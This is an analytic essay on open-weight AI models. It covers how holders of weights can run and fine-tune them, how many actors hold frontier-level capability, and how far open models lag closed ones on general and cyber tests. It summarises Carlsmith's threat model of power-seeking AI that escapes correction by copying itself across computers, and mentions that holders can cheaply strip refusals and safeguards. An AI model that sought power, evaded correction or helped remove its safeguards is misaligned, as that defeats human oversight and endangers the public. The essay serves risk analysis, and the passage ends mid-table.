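# Open-weight AI models and the number of actors with frontier-level capability

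## Open weights and the question of whom correction must reach

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. A company, university or individual with enough computing hardware can then run the model without asking its developer, and can train it further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead keep the weights of their leading models and let others use the models through an online service.

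If an advanced AI system turned out to be dangerous, the parties that would have to act to correct the problem might include everyone who holds a copy of a comparable model. A common estimate counts only the companies that train the most capable models from scratch, and arrives at a handful. If copies of comparable models are on other people's machines all over the world, that estimate may be much too low.

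### What a holder of weights has

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token (a short word or a piece of one). The weights are the multipliers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, put the file at about 5.6 terabytes with two bytes per weight, or about 1.4 terabytes with each weight rounded to half a byte. No single consumer graphics card can hold even the smaller version, but people can copy the file like any other.

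Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of making a model. The developer starts from random weights, feeds in an enormous quantity of text and has the model predict each next token. A program then measures the error and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, L(w) for the size of the error, ∇L(w) for how the error changes as each weight changes, and η for the size of the step. After enough repetitions the developer has a base model, which continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Baidu released one, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, on 5 November 2026. The Vietnamese outlet CafeF, in *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?*, described it as a model that has acquired its knowledge but has had no practice in conversation.

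Post-training covers everything after pretraining. Developers show the base model good answers, reward it for solving problems (reinforcement learning) and train it to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples, typically uses the same kind of update as pretraining but starts from finished weights instead of random ones. So whoever has the weights can carry on where the developer stopped. K3.1 Pro shows how much a developer can do at this stage. According to IT之家, Moonshot made it by putting the earlier Kimi K3 through large-scale reinforcement learning in several hundred fields and replacing some of its layers. K3's weights were already public by then, so another organisation with enough computing power could have started from the same model.

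Someone who uses a closed model sends text to a server and gets text back. The developer can read the traffic, filter it, close an account, or change the model for every customer at once. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer that runs a service and also publishes weights, changed a model this way in September. It announced that from 04:00 UTC on the 14th, all requests for its older V4-Pro model would go to the new V4.1-Flash. The switch did not affect copies of DeepSeek models on other people's computers.

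Anyone with the hardware can easily start such a copy. On Hugging Face, the website where most developers post their weights, DeepSeek's instructions for V4.1-Flash include one command to install the serving software and another to start the model on the user's own machine. Requests then go to that machine, not to DeepSeek. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that the fintech company Revolut had 2,000 engineers writing code with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on Revolut's own servers.

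Revolut counts as a holder because it has the weights and can run them. Many people who use open-weight models are not holders. They buy access from a host, a company that runs the model on its servers and charges for it. Tom's Hardware noted in *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* that such hosts have at times undercut DeepSeek's own prices. A host's customers are in the same position as a closed model's customers, except that they get the model from the host instead of the developer.

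Openness also has limits. CafeF pointed out that publishers usually keep their training data and methods to themselves. They also attach licences of varying strictness. V4.1-Flash has the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions. K3.1 Pro's licence lets people use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, but a company that sells access to it and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Such a licence gives Moonshot a legal claim against a large, visible business, but no way to shut the model off.

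### From Llama to Kimi

Meta started the modern run of open-weight releases. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Meta released Llama 2 that July under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

These models were well behind the best closed ones. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, the safety researcher Stephen Casper recalled that a year earlier "frontier AI" had usually meant a few closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Llama 3 perhaps "some sort of distant fourth". He dated the change to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in text before it answers. Ege Erdil, in an essay listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, judged that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Casper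 had expected R1's success to be short-lived, but by his account a powerful new open-weight model then appeared every few weeks.

Outsiders came to modify Alibaba's Qwen models more than any other family. By March 2026 users had posted more variants of Alibaba's models on Hugging Face than of Google's and Meta's combined, according to an MIT Technology Review report cited in Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Xinhua also reported that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads on the site. Xinhua is China's state news agency and presents open weights as a remedy for a Western "oligopoly", but it took both figures from other sources.

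The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came mostly from China. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot still published the weights on 27 July, which let other organisations run K3 without using Moonshot's machines. Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 on 4 September, DeepSeek with V4.1-Flash on 10 September (revised in October), and the phone maker Xiaomi with MiMo-V2.6-Pro later in September. In May, Epoch AI had found that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months.

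The field is wider than these few names. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a curated index, listed 817 open models from 270 organisations in September 2026.

In the autumn some of the same developers began to withhold or delay their weights. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November but kept the weights, which it had not done with earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). It promised to open the small and mid-size models of the series, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, and on 4 December Hugging Face introduced Qwen 4 models for people's own devices (merve and Yakefu, 2026, *Welcome Qwen 4*). Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November to paying subscribers only, promising to publish the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). Xataka was sceptical and read the delay as a way to make users pay, with safety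 as the official reason. Z.ai had kept its word on GLM-5.3, though, publishing the weights two weeks after launch under a stricter licence than before.

Here is where the newest releases stood:

| Model | Launch (2026) | Weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 23 October | Public since 4 November | Metro Libre |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | 4 November | Promised, no date | CafeF |
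| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base (Baidu) | 5 November | Public, base model only | CafeF |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | 16 November | Closed | Stan |
| GLM-5.4 (Z.ai) | By 23 November | Not public on 23 November, promised without a date | Willison |
| Qwen 4 on-device models (Alibaba) | By 4 December | Introduced on Hugging Face | merve and Yakefu |

Governments have also started to take an interest. In October, *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. The draft would automatically approve open-source technology, and Brand and Lambert thought the alarm about the proposal was overblown. The US Department of Homeland Security issued an order restricting DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement.

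The supply of new open-weight models near the frontier depends on decisions by perhaps half a dozen companies, which could stop releasing weights. That would affect only future models, because anyone who has already downloaded K3.1 Pro would still have it.

### Carlsmith on actors and correction

The number of holders matters because of arguments about how AI could go badly wrong. Joseph Carlsmith set out one of the most careful of these arguments in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It has six premises about the years up to 2070: (1) people will be able to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and beat the best humans at tasks that confer power; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but look attractive to deploy; (4) some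 deployed systems will seek power in very damaging ways; (5) this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%.

The number of actors is part of his answer to why anyone would deploy a dangerous system. Once some actors can build these systems, he expects more and more to gain the ability unless somebody works to prevent it. They will differ in what they believe, what they want and what pressures they face. Most may be careful, but with enough of them some probably won't be. One might overrate the safety of its own system, another might care more about profit than about harm to others, and a third might operate where no regulator or court puts pressure on it. Small risks also add up across many actors, even if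 no single deployment is very dangerous.

Carlsmith qualifies this by noting that safety can be correlated even between actors who don't communicate. If safe systems turn out to be easy to build, nearly everyone will find it easy, and the number of actors will matter little. Competition has put pressure on safety in other industries, such as pharmaceuticals, without ruining it, so he treats the size of the effect as an empirical question. He is also unsure who will end up with the strongest systems, since actors who skimp on safety might advance faster, but cautious actors tend to have more money and talent.

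Carlsmith counts as actors those able to *create* advanced systems. That was a natural way to count in 2021, and the number would grow as fast as organisations learned to build such systems. But once one organisation pretrains a model and publishes the weights, a great many others can deploy it the same week, including some that could never have built it. If Carlsmith's reasoning about differing caution holds for builders, it should also hold for anyone who decides how to deploy a capable system.

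Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean noticing that an AI system is seeking power in unintended ways and stopping it. His easy case is a laboratory that sees its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. His hard case is a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Open weights require a slightly broader definition, because a person can also put an obedient model to harmful use. Here, correction means finding dangerous behaviour or use of an AI system and fixing, restricting or withdrawing the system in time.

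Carlsmith thinks correction might well be enough. Early failures in weak systems ("warning shots") could alert people, and serious incidents could lead to recalls, laws and treaties. He cites nuclear power and human cloning as technologies that societies have held back from. But he doubts that warnings alone will be enough, because people can recognise a problem without solving it, more capable systems will be better at avoiding behaviour that gets them caught, and some actors will continue despite the warnings. He compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions kept rising, partly because of "the multiplicity of relevant actors". He thinks an adequate response to AI risk would probably have to address the number of actors in a position to take the risk, as well as the difficulty of making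 systems safe and the incentives to deploy them anyway.

The number of actors with a dangerous capability affects how easily the danger can be corrected. Suppose researchers discover that a certain kind of model can help an amateur do something catastrophic, and that five laboratories run every model of that kind as a service. The five chief executives can hold a call, and each company can change its service that day. Outsiders can test whether it did, and a government that wants to compel the change knows which companies to contact.

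If several thousand organisations and individuals hold the weights, nobody has a list of them. They live under different laws, some are anonymous, and no outsider can check what runs on a private server. Even if most of them mean well, they are unlikely all to keep to an agreement. If each party complies with probability 0.99, independently of the rest, all five laboratories comply with probability 0.99⁵, about 95%, but a thousand holders all comply with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.004%. A failure rate that is tolerable among five laboratories therefore makes at least one defector almost certain among a thousand holders. Real holders are not independent, which is Carlsmith's point about correlation, and the calculation matters only if one or two defectors can do serious damage.

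### The argument in five premises

The case for counting holders, and not only the companies that pretrain, comes down to this:

1. The best open-weight models perform at or near the level of the best closed models.
2. Many parties besides the publishers can run these models, on hardware they own or rent.
3. Those parties can change the models, for instance by removing safeguards (the trained refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop harmful use) or by adding skills, for far less than pretraining costs.
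4. After release, neither the publisher nor anyone else can reliably find, repair or withdraw the copies.
5. What each holder does with its copy makes a difference to whether dangerous AI causes serious harm.

Therefore the parties that correction must reach far outnumber the pretraining developers, and anyone who counts only those developers badly understates the task.

Someone can accept this conclusion about the size of the task and still favour open weights because they think the benefits are worth it. Casper, who worries about these models more than most, also credits them with spreading power and making a good deal of safety research possible.

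The argument needs all five premises, and it fails in a different way depending on which one is false. If open-weight models trailed the frontier by many years, many actors would hold them, but the world would already have adapted to systems of that capability. If only a few dozen hosts had the hardware to run them, a regulator could work from a list of hosts. If holders could run a model but not alter it, every copy would keep the safeguards the publisher had trained into it, and most correction would happen before release. If someone could reach the copies, a single recall would cover them all.

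The other premises could all be true even if the premise about each holder's conduct were false. Thousands of parties might hold near-frontier models, remove the refusals and stay beyond anyone's reach, while a few very large operators still accounted for nearly all the danger, or while defenders with better models contained whatever the small holders did. In either case, the count of holders would be correct but would be a poor measure of how hard correction is.

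## Ways to count the actors

People who argue about open weights often mean different groups when they talk about "the actors". It helps to keep four counts apart:

- pretraining developers at the frontier: organisations that train their own base models from scratch and whose models are at or near the best at a stated date
- publishers of near-frontier weights: the pretraining developers that release such models for download
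- holders above a stated capability level at a stated date: parties that have the weights of a model at least that capable and can run it on hardware they own or rent
- the effective number, which weights each party by its share of the computing power that runs such models

### Developers, publishers and holders

A count of pretraining developers shows who could build something more capable than anything that exists now. The list is short because frontier training is so expensive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the largest: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Moonshot and DeepSeek also train base models, so the count depends partly on how far behind the best a developer can be and still be included.

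The choice between a fixed and a moving compute threshold will matter more each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models will have taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, the threshold the EU's AI Act uses for models with "systemic risk". If the threshold instead moves to include only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year. One developer can train several models, but the number of developers would probably follow the same pattern, growing under a fixed threshold and staying roughly level under a moving one.

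Perhaps half a dozen publishers of open-weight models are near the frontier, compared with 270 organisations in the Interconnects index. A company can publish open-weight models and still keep its best models closed, as OpenAI does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) noted that OpenAI had released its first open-weight models since 2019.

Groups other than publishers can also supply weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the publisher Z.ai, points out that a skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and post the result for others to download. Such a team is not a publisher in the sense used here, because it did not pretrain the model.

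A count of actors needs both a capability level and a date, because the number of actors above a fixed level rises over time while the leaders move further ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes this to improvements in chips and algorithms. These improvements make it cheaper to train a model to a given performance, so more actors can afford it (the "access effect"). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements let the biggest spenders reach a higher performance than before (the "performance effect").

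Pilz and colleagues distinguish between a fixed and a moving level of capability when they discuss training, and the same distinction applies to holders. If the level is fixed, such as "as good at finding software vulnerabilities as the best closed model of January 2026", the number of holders above it will tend to grow with every release and every new data centre. If the level moves, such as "within six months of the best closed model", the number could fall sharply on the day a closed laboratory releases a much better model, even though no holder has lost any capability. Both counts are legitimate, but people who cite one to dispute the other are measuring different things.

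Tse and colleagues sort the possible users of open weights into four tiers. Ordinary users run models with off-the-shelf tools and published tricks for getting round refusals. Skilled developers can fine-tune on a single server. Professional teams can retrain a model fully and build systems around it, and well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to a model developer's. A release makes the model available to all four tiers. For the largest models, though, Tse and colleagues expect the risk of misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes so much hardware and expertise. The number of actors who gain frontier-level capability from a release can therefore be far smaller than the number who download it.

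### The effective number

A plain head count gives a student with one rented server the same weight as OpenAI. Political scientists had a similar problem with small parties. In 1979 people spoke of "two-and-a-half-party" systems when a third party was marginal, and Laakso and Taagepera (1979), in *"Effective" Number of Parties*, suggested that Mexico, where one party was so much larger than the rest, could count as a one-and-a-half-party system. They wanted a number that took relative size into account, and their measure does so with this formula:

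N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²) = 1/Σs²

Each s is one party's share of the votes or seats. Three parties with 45%, 45% and 10% give 1/(0.2025 + 0.2025 + 0.01), or about 2.4.

Economists already used the sum of squared shares, which *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration* (Adajar, Berndt and Conti, 2019) traces to Albert Hirschman. He used its square root in a 1945 study of foreign trade, and Orris Herfindahl independently developed the sum in a 1950 dissertation on the American steel industry. The sum is now the standard index of market concentration. In 1969 Morris Adelman proposed interpreting its reciprocal as the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index.

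Squaring the shares has a simple interpretation, which Adajar and colleagues find in ecology, where the same formula measures species diversity. If two chips are picked at random from all those running frontier-level models, the chance that a party with share s uses both is s × s. Adding this up over all parties gives the chance that the two chips have the same user. With five equal laboratories that chance is one in five, so the effective number is 5.

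Real laboratories have unequal computing power. Epoch AI measures it in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, and its median estimates for December 2025 were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. Their shares of the combined total give an effective number of about 4.5. The estimates are rough (Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million), but the effective number for five laboratories cannot exceed 5.

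Now add open weights. Suppose five equal laboratories and 10,000 equal holders together have all the computing power that runs frontier-level models, and the holders' combined share is p. Each laboratory has (1 − p)/5 and each holder p/10,000, so

N = 1 / [(1 − p)²/5 + p²/10,000]

| Holders' combined share | Each laboratory's share | Head count | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No holders | 20% | 5 | 5 |
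| 10% | 18% | 10,005 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 10% | 10,005 | 20 |
| 90% | 2% | 10,005 | 481 |

The head count is the same in the last three rows, while the effective number goes from barely above five to nearly five hundred. The effective number depends almost entirely on the holders' combined computing power, rather than on how many there are. If a million holders shared the 10% instead of ten thousand, the effective number would still be 6.2. It cannot exceed 5/(1 − p)² for any number of holders, as long as the laboratories are at least as large as the holders.

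This makes the effective number easier to estimate than the number of holders. Rosenbluth (1955), in *Measures of Concentration*, observed that in industries with many very small firms, a sample is enough to estimate total output accurately, but counting the firms would be very expensive. The same is probably true of small holders. An estimate of their combined share would be enough for the formula, even if nobody could list them.

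The effective number cannot replace a head count. Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties* warns against using it as one, because a value of 3.00 can come from three parties or from twenty-three. In markets, Adajar and colleagues note, small firms may restrain large ones, and an index that gives small firms almost no weight won't reflect this. With AI, though, the worry is usually that one very small holder might do something terrible, and that holder would add almost nothing to the effective number.

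The count also depends on whether the shares measure the chips actors use or the chips they own. Trinity College Dublin makes a similar distinction between a party system measured by votes and the same system measured by seats. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, and Epoch AI's ownership figures credit rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. On that basis, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI computing power it tracked at the end of 2025. If those five split their 71% equally and every other owner's share were vanishingly small, the effective number of owners would be about 10. Any other division would make it lower.

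Counting the users of chips instead of their owners gives a higher upper limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a reference figure of 16 million H100-equivalents for the chips in operation worldwide, of which the five frontier developers probably used less than half. Given the laboratory estimates above, the effective number of users could be as high as about 31 if the remaining chips were spread very thinly. The counts of owners and users both cover all AI chips, including those used to select advertisements and videos. The argument about open weights requires a count for only the chips that run frontier-level models, and nobody has published a breakdown of those. The two counts do show that ownership is more concentrated than use may be, which matters to a government that wants to act through the cloud companies.

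### Who counts as a holder

Most cases are easy to decide, but a few test the definition.

A company can change a model without ever having the weights by sending its own examples to an online service, which fine-tunes the model on them and runs the result on the service's machines. Tse and colleagues note that customers can use such services to override safeguards even in hosted models, so the company could end up with a less guarded system than other customers have. It is still not a holder, because the service keeps the altered weights and can delete them or close the account. It would become a holder if the service gave it the weights.

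European law draws this line differently because its purpose is to assign legal duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider under the AI Act only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company selling a product built on a lightly tuned model is the provider of that product but takes on no additional duties as a provider of the model. A regulator who counted model providers would therefore leave out nearly everyone who fine-tunes, including people who have cheaply removed the refusals from their own copy of a model.

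A host with thousands of clients counts as one holder, since none of the clients has the weights. In the worked example with a 50% share, suppose all 10,000 holders gave up their own machines and moved their demand to a single host. The head count would fall from 10,005 to 6, and the effective number would fall from 20 to 3.3, which is lower than with the five laboratories alone.

When one company hosts another's model, it can also be unclear whose model it is. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its Azure service, and Epoch AI considers it debatable whether the chips used for this count as OpenAI's, since OpenAI gets some of the revenue but has no operational control. For correcting a model, the useful test is who can change or stop it. Someone who rents a bare server and installs Kimi K3.1 Pro can do both, so they count as a holder. The cloud company could cut off the server, but it may not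 know what is running there.

Someone who downloads a 1.4-terabyte model but has no suitable hardware and can't afford to rent any isn't a holder yet. A company that has the hardware but leaves the downloaded model unused is a holder, because it could start running it tomorrow, but its share of the computing power in use is zero, so it adds nothing to the effective number. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of release decisions, treats getting the weights and being able to use them as separate events. For a model as large as Kimi K3, it dates effective access from the moment an actor has both the weights and whatever else it needs to run them. Download figures can therefore mislead in either direction, because they include people who can't run the model and leave out organisations that have suitable machines but haven't downloaded it.

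Whether a firm with a weaker, compressed copy of a model counts depends on the capability level chosen. The 4-bit version of K3.1 Pro, for example, may have lost some of the full model's skill, so it may fall short on tasks where the full version only just reaches that level. The fair procedure is to test the copy that the firm can run. Even then, the result may not last, because the firm might later rent enough hardware for the full version or improve its own copy by further training. Tse and colleagues recommend judging open weights by what a well-resourced actor could get out of them through fine-tuning, rather than by their performance on release. That standard suits a publisher deciding whether to release a model, but using it to count today's holders would credit many small firms with skills they can't yet extract.

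Someone who steals a closed model's weights and has the machines to run them is also a holder, so there could be holders even if every developer kept its weights private. Commey lists several ways a determined actor could get a comparable capability: theft, leaks, independent development, distillation (training one model on another's outputs), access through resellers and rival releases. In Commey's model the rates of these routes add up, so closing one slows the actor down without stopping it. Buying access through a reseller doesn't make someone a holder, because they can use the model but don't get its weights, and the developer can still cut off the account if it finds it.

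### Matching the count to the harm

In the example where the holders have 10% of the computing power, five is the correct number of pretraining developers. It is about a fifth below the effective number of actors, and too low by a factor of 2,000 as a count of everyone who can run such a model. Whether counting the developers "badly understates" the number of actors therefore depends on which count is meant, and the right count depends on the harm in question.

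For dangers that appear first in the most capable models, the relevant count is the number of pretraining developers. A system that can evade human control, if anyone builds one, will most likely emerge in the laboratory that spends the most on training. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of such developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Later it may not be enough, because capabilities that begin in one laboratory can spread to many actors. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, though they would add it if that changed.

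For flaws that every copy of a model inherits, the relevant count is the number of publishers. If a few open models underlie a large share of applications, a bias or security hole in one of them can cause failures in many places at once. One company can fix the flaw before release, but a later fix works only where users install it.

For deliberate misuse that needs only one capable model and one determined person, such as getting help to make a pathogen, the count should include all holders of a model capable enough for the task. That level may be well below the frontier, and a model two years behind the best could exceed it. Most of these holders would be hospitals, universities, security teams and others who mean no harm, so the count shows where misuse could happen but doesn't measure how likely it is.

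The effective number is suited to assessing harms that grow with computing power. Flooding a country with persuasive messages, running very many AI agents at once, and gaining a lasting economic or military advantage all take many chips. An actor with a single server can contribute little to any of these, so a government worried about them could reasonably start with the largest users of computing power and work down.

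## How close open-weight models are to the frontier

The first premise is that the best open-weight models perform at or near the level of the best closed ones. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. No open-weight model passed 150 until 20 April 2026, when Moonshot published Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. So open-weight models took over eight months to reach the August 2025 frontier, and at the end of April 2026 they were still well behind the newest closed model.

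Frontier-level capability can mean reaching a fixed threshold, such as GPT-5's level in August 2025, or matching the best current models. A fixed threshold suits tasks such as finding a flaw in a particular piece of software, which doesn't get harder when a laboratory releases a better model. In contests, the result depends on how an actor's model compares with its opponent's best model, so comparison with the current best is more suitable.

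Open-weight models are linked to the number of actors with frontier-level capability by the lag, which is the time between a closed model first reaching a capability level and an open-weight model matching it. If the lag stays at four months, anyone can download a model that matches the frontier of four months earlier, but not the current frontier.

### From scores to months

Epoch AI measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 in four steps:

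1. Take the open-weight model with the highest ECI score up to that day.
2. Compare it with the models that held the overall record at earlier dates.
3. Find the latest date on which the record holder was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
4. Count the days since then.

The average over all the days was four months. An earlier study by Epoch AI, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had found three.

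The estimated lag depends heavily on how Epoch AI defines "significantly." Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch AI redraws its benchmark results at random many times and recalculates the index each time. If the open-weight model beats an old record holder in at least 5% of these redraws, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up, even though the closed model may probably still be better. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six, which is a bigger difference than the one between the two studies.

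Epoch AI also measured the gap in points. On an average day in 2026, the best closed model was 8 points ahead of the best open-weight one (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), compared with about 7 points in the earlier study. Epoch AI likens 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The record score rose by roughly 1.1 points a month over that period, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Four, six and seven months are all defensible estimates of the gap. The four-month figure, which is quoted most often, is the most favorable to open-weight models.

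The lag also depends on which score is used to measure it. Open-weight models took more than eight months to pass GPT-5's score. But K2.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed K2.6's score by 18 November 2025, only five months before K2.6 came out. Closed models improve in jumps, and GPT-5 held the record for some time, so a small difference in score can change the lag by months.

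Between open-weight releases, the lag grows by one day each day. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and counted the days between each open-weight release and the first public closed model with at least the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but it was 93 days behind. It scored 337, and the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

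| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

These figures somewhat understate the lag of open-weight models, because it is shortest on the day each model is released. Epoch AI's daily average includes the time between releases, so it better reflects the lag on a typical day.

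It is harder to tell whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), by analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that it is. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measures, on benchmarks suited to each, how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began the era. In the reasoning era this took eight and a half months, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. The paper concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era.

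Three eras allow only two comparisons, and in the second the lag fell by closer to a third than a half if GPT-5.2 is the model to match. Choosing the starting points also requires judgement. Raschka's 130 days for the original R1 are counted from OpenAI's release of o1-preview, so on that index R1 had caught up four months before Cloutier and colleagues thought it had. Epoch AI's averages rose slightly. The evidence fits a lag that has varied between roughly two and eight months since 2024, without a clear trend.

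### What the American and British testers found

Two government bodies have tested open-weight models themselves. One of them, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI's method comes from school testing, where examiners want to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the model solves the task with probability

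p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and each additional 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. The frontier model closest in ability to V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

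CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same approach to the model that Z.ai published on 16 June. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so it lagged by six months. On cybersecurity it matched Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on cloud servers it controlled and checked the set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks.

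*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two kinds of test from the summer of 2026. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or breaking into a web application. Eighteen are suited to someone with a technical background and little security experience, 25 to an apprentice, 19 to a practitioner with several years' experience, and eight to an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

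In the second kind of test, the model attacks a simulated corporate network on its own. The network AISI describes most fully, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten runs. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the cyber frontier. AISI gives these runs less weight than the narrow tasks because they come from only a few simulated networks. A stall could also mean either that the model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or that it loses track of a long plan.

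Taking both tests together, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind. In its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The newer open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

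AISI warned against reading its result as a forecast. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it had seen, and no open-weight model had yet matched them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3, the first open-weight candidate to match them, fell short. On the multi-step attack test "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten runs, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

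The best open-weight model improved a good deal in about six weeks but was still far behind the frontier. By October, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that it matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, which is at the long end of AISI's range. The gap may have widened, as one would expect after the jumps in April, but this comparison doesn't prove it because the indices differ. Epoch AI also found a gap of about seven months on an unrelated skill, judging from photographs how far someone has got with assembling IKEA furniture.

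| Measured by | Tasks | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General, January 2023 to October 2025 | Best on each day | 3 months |
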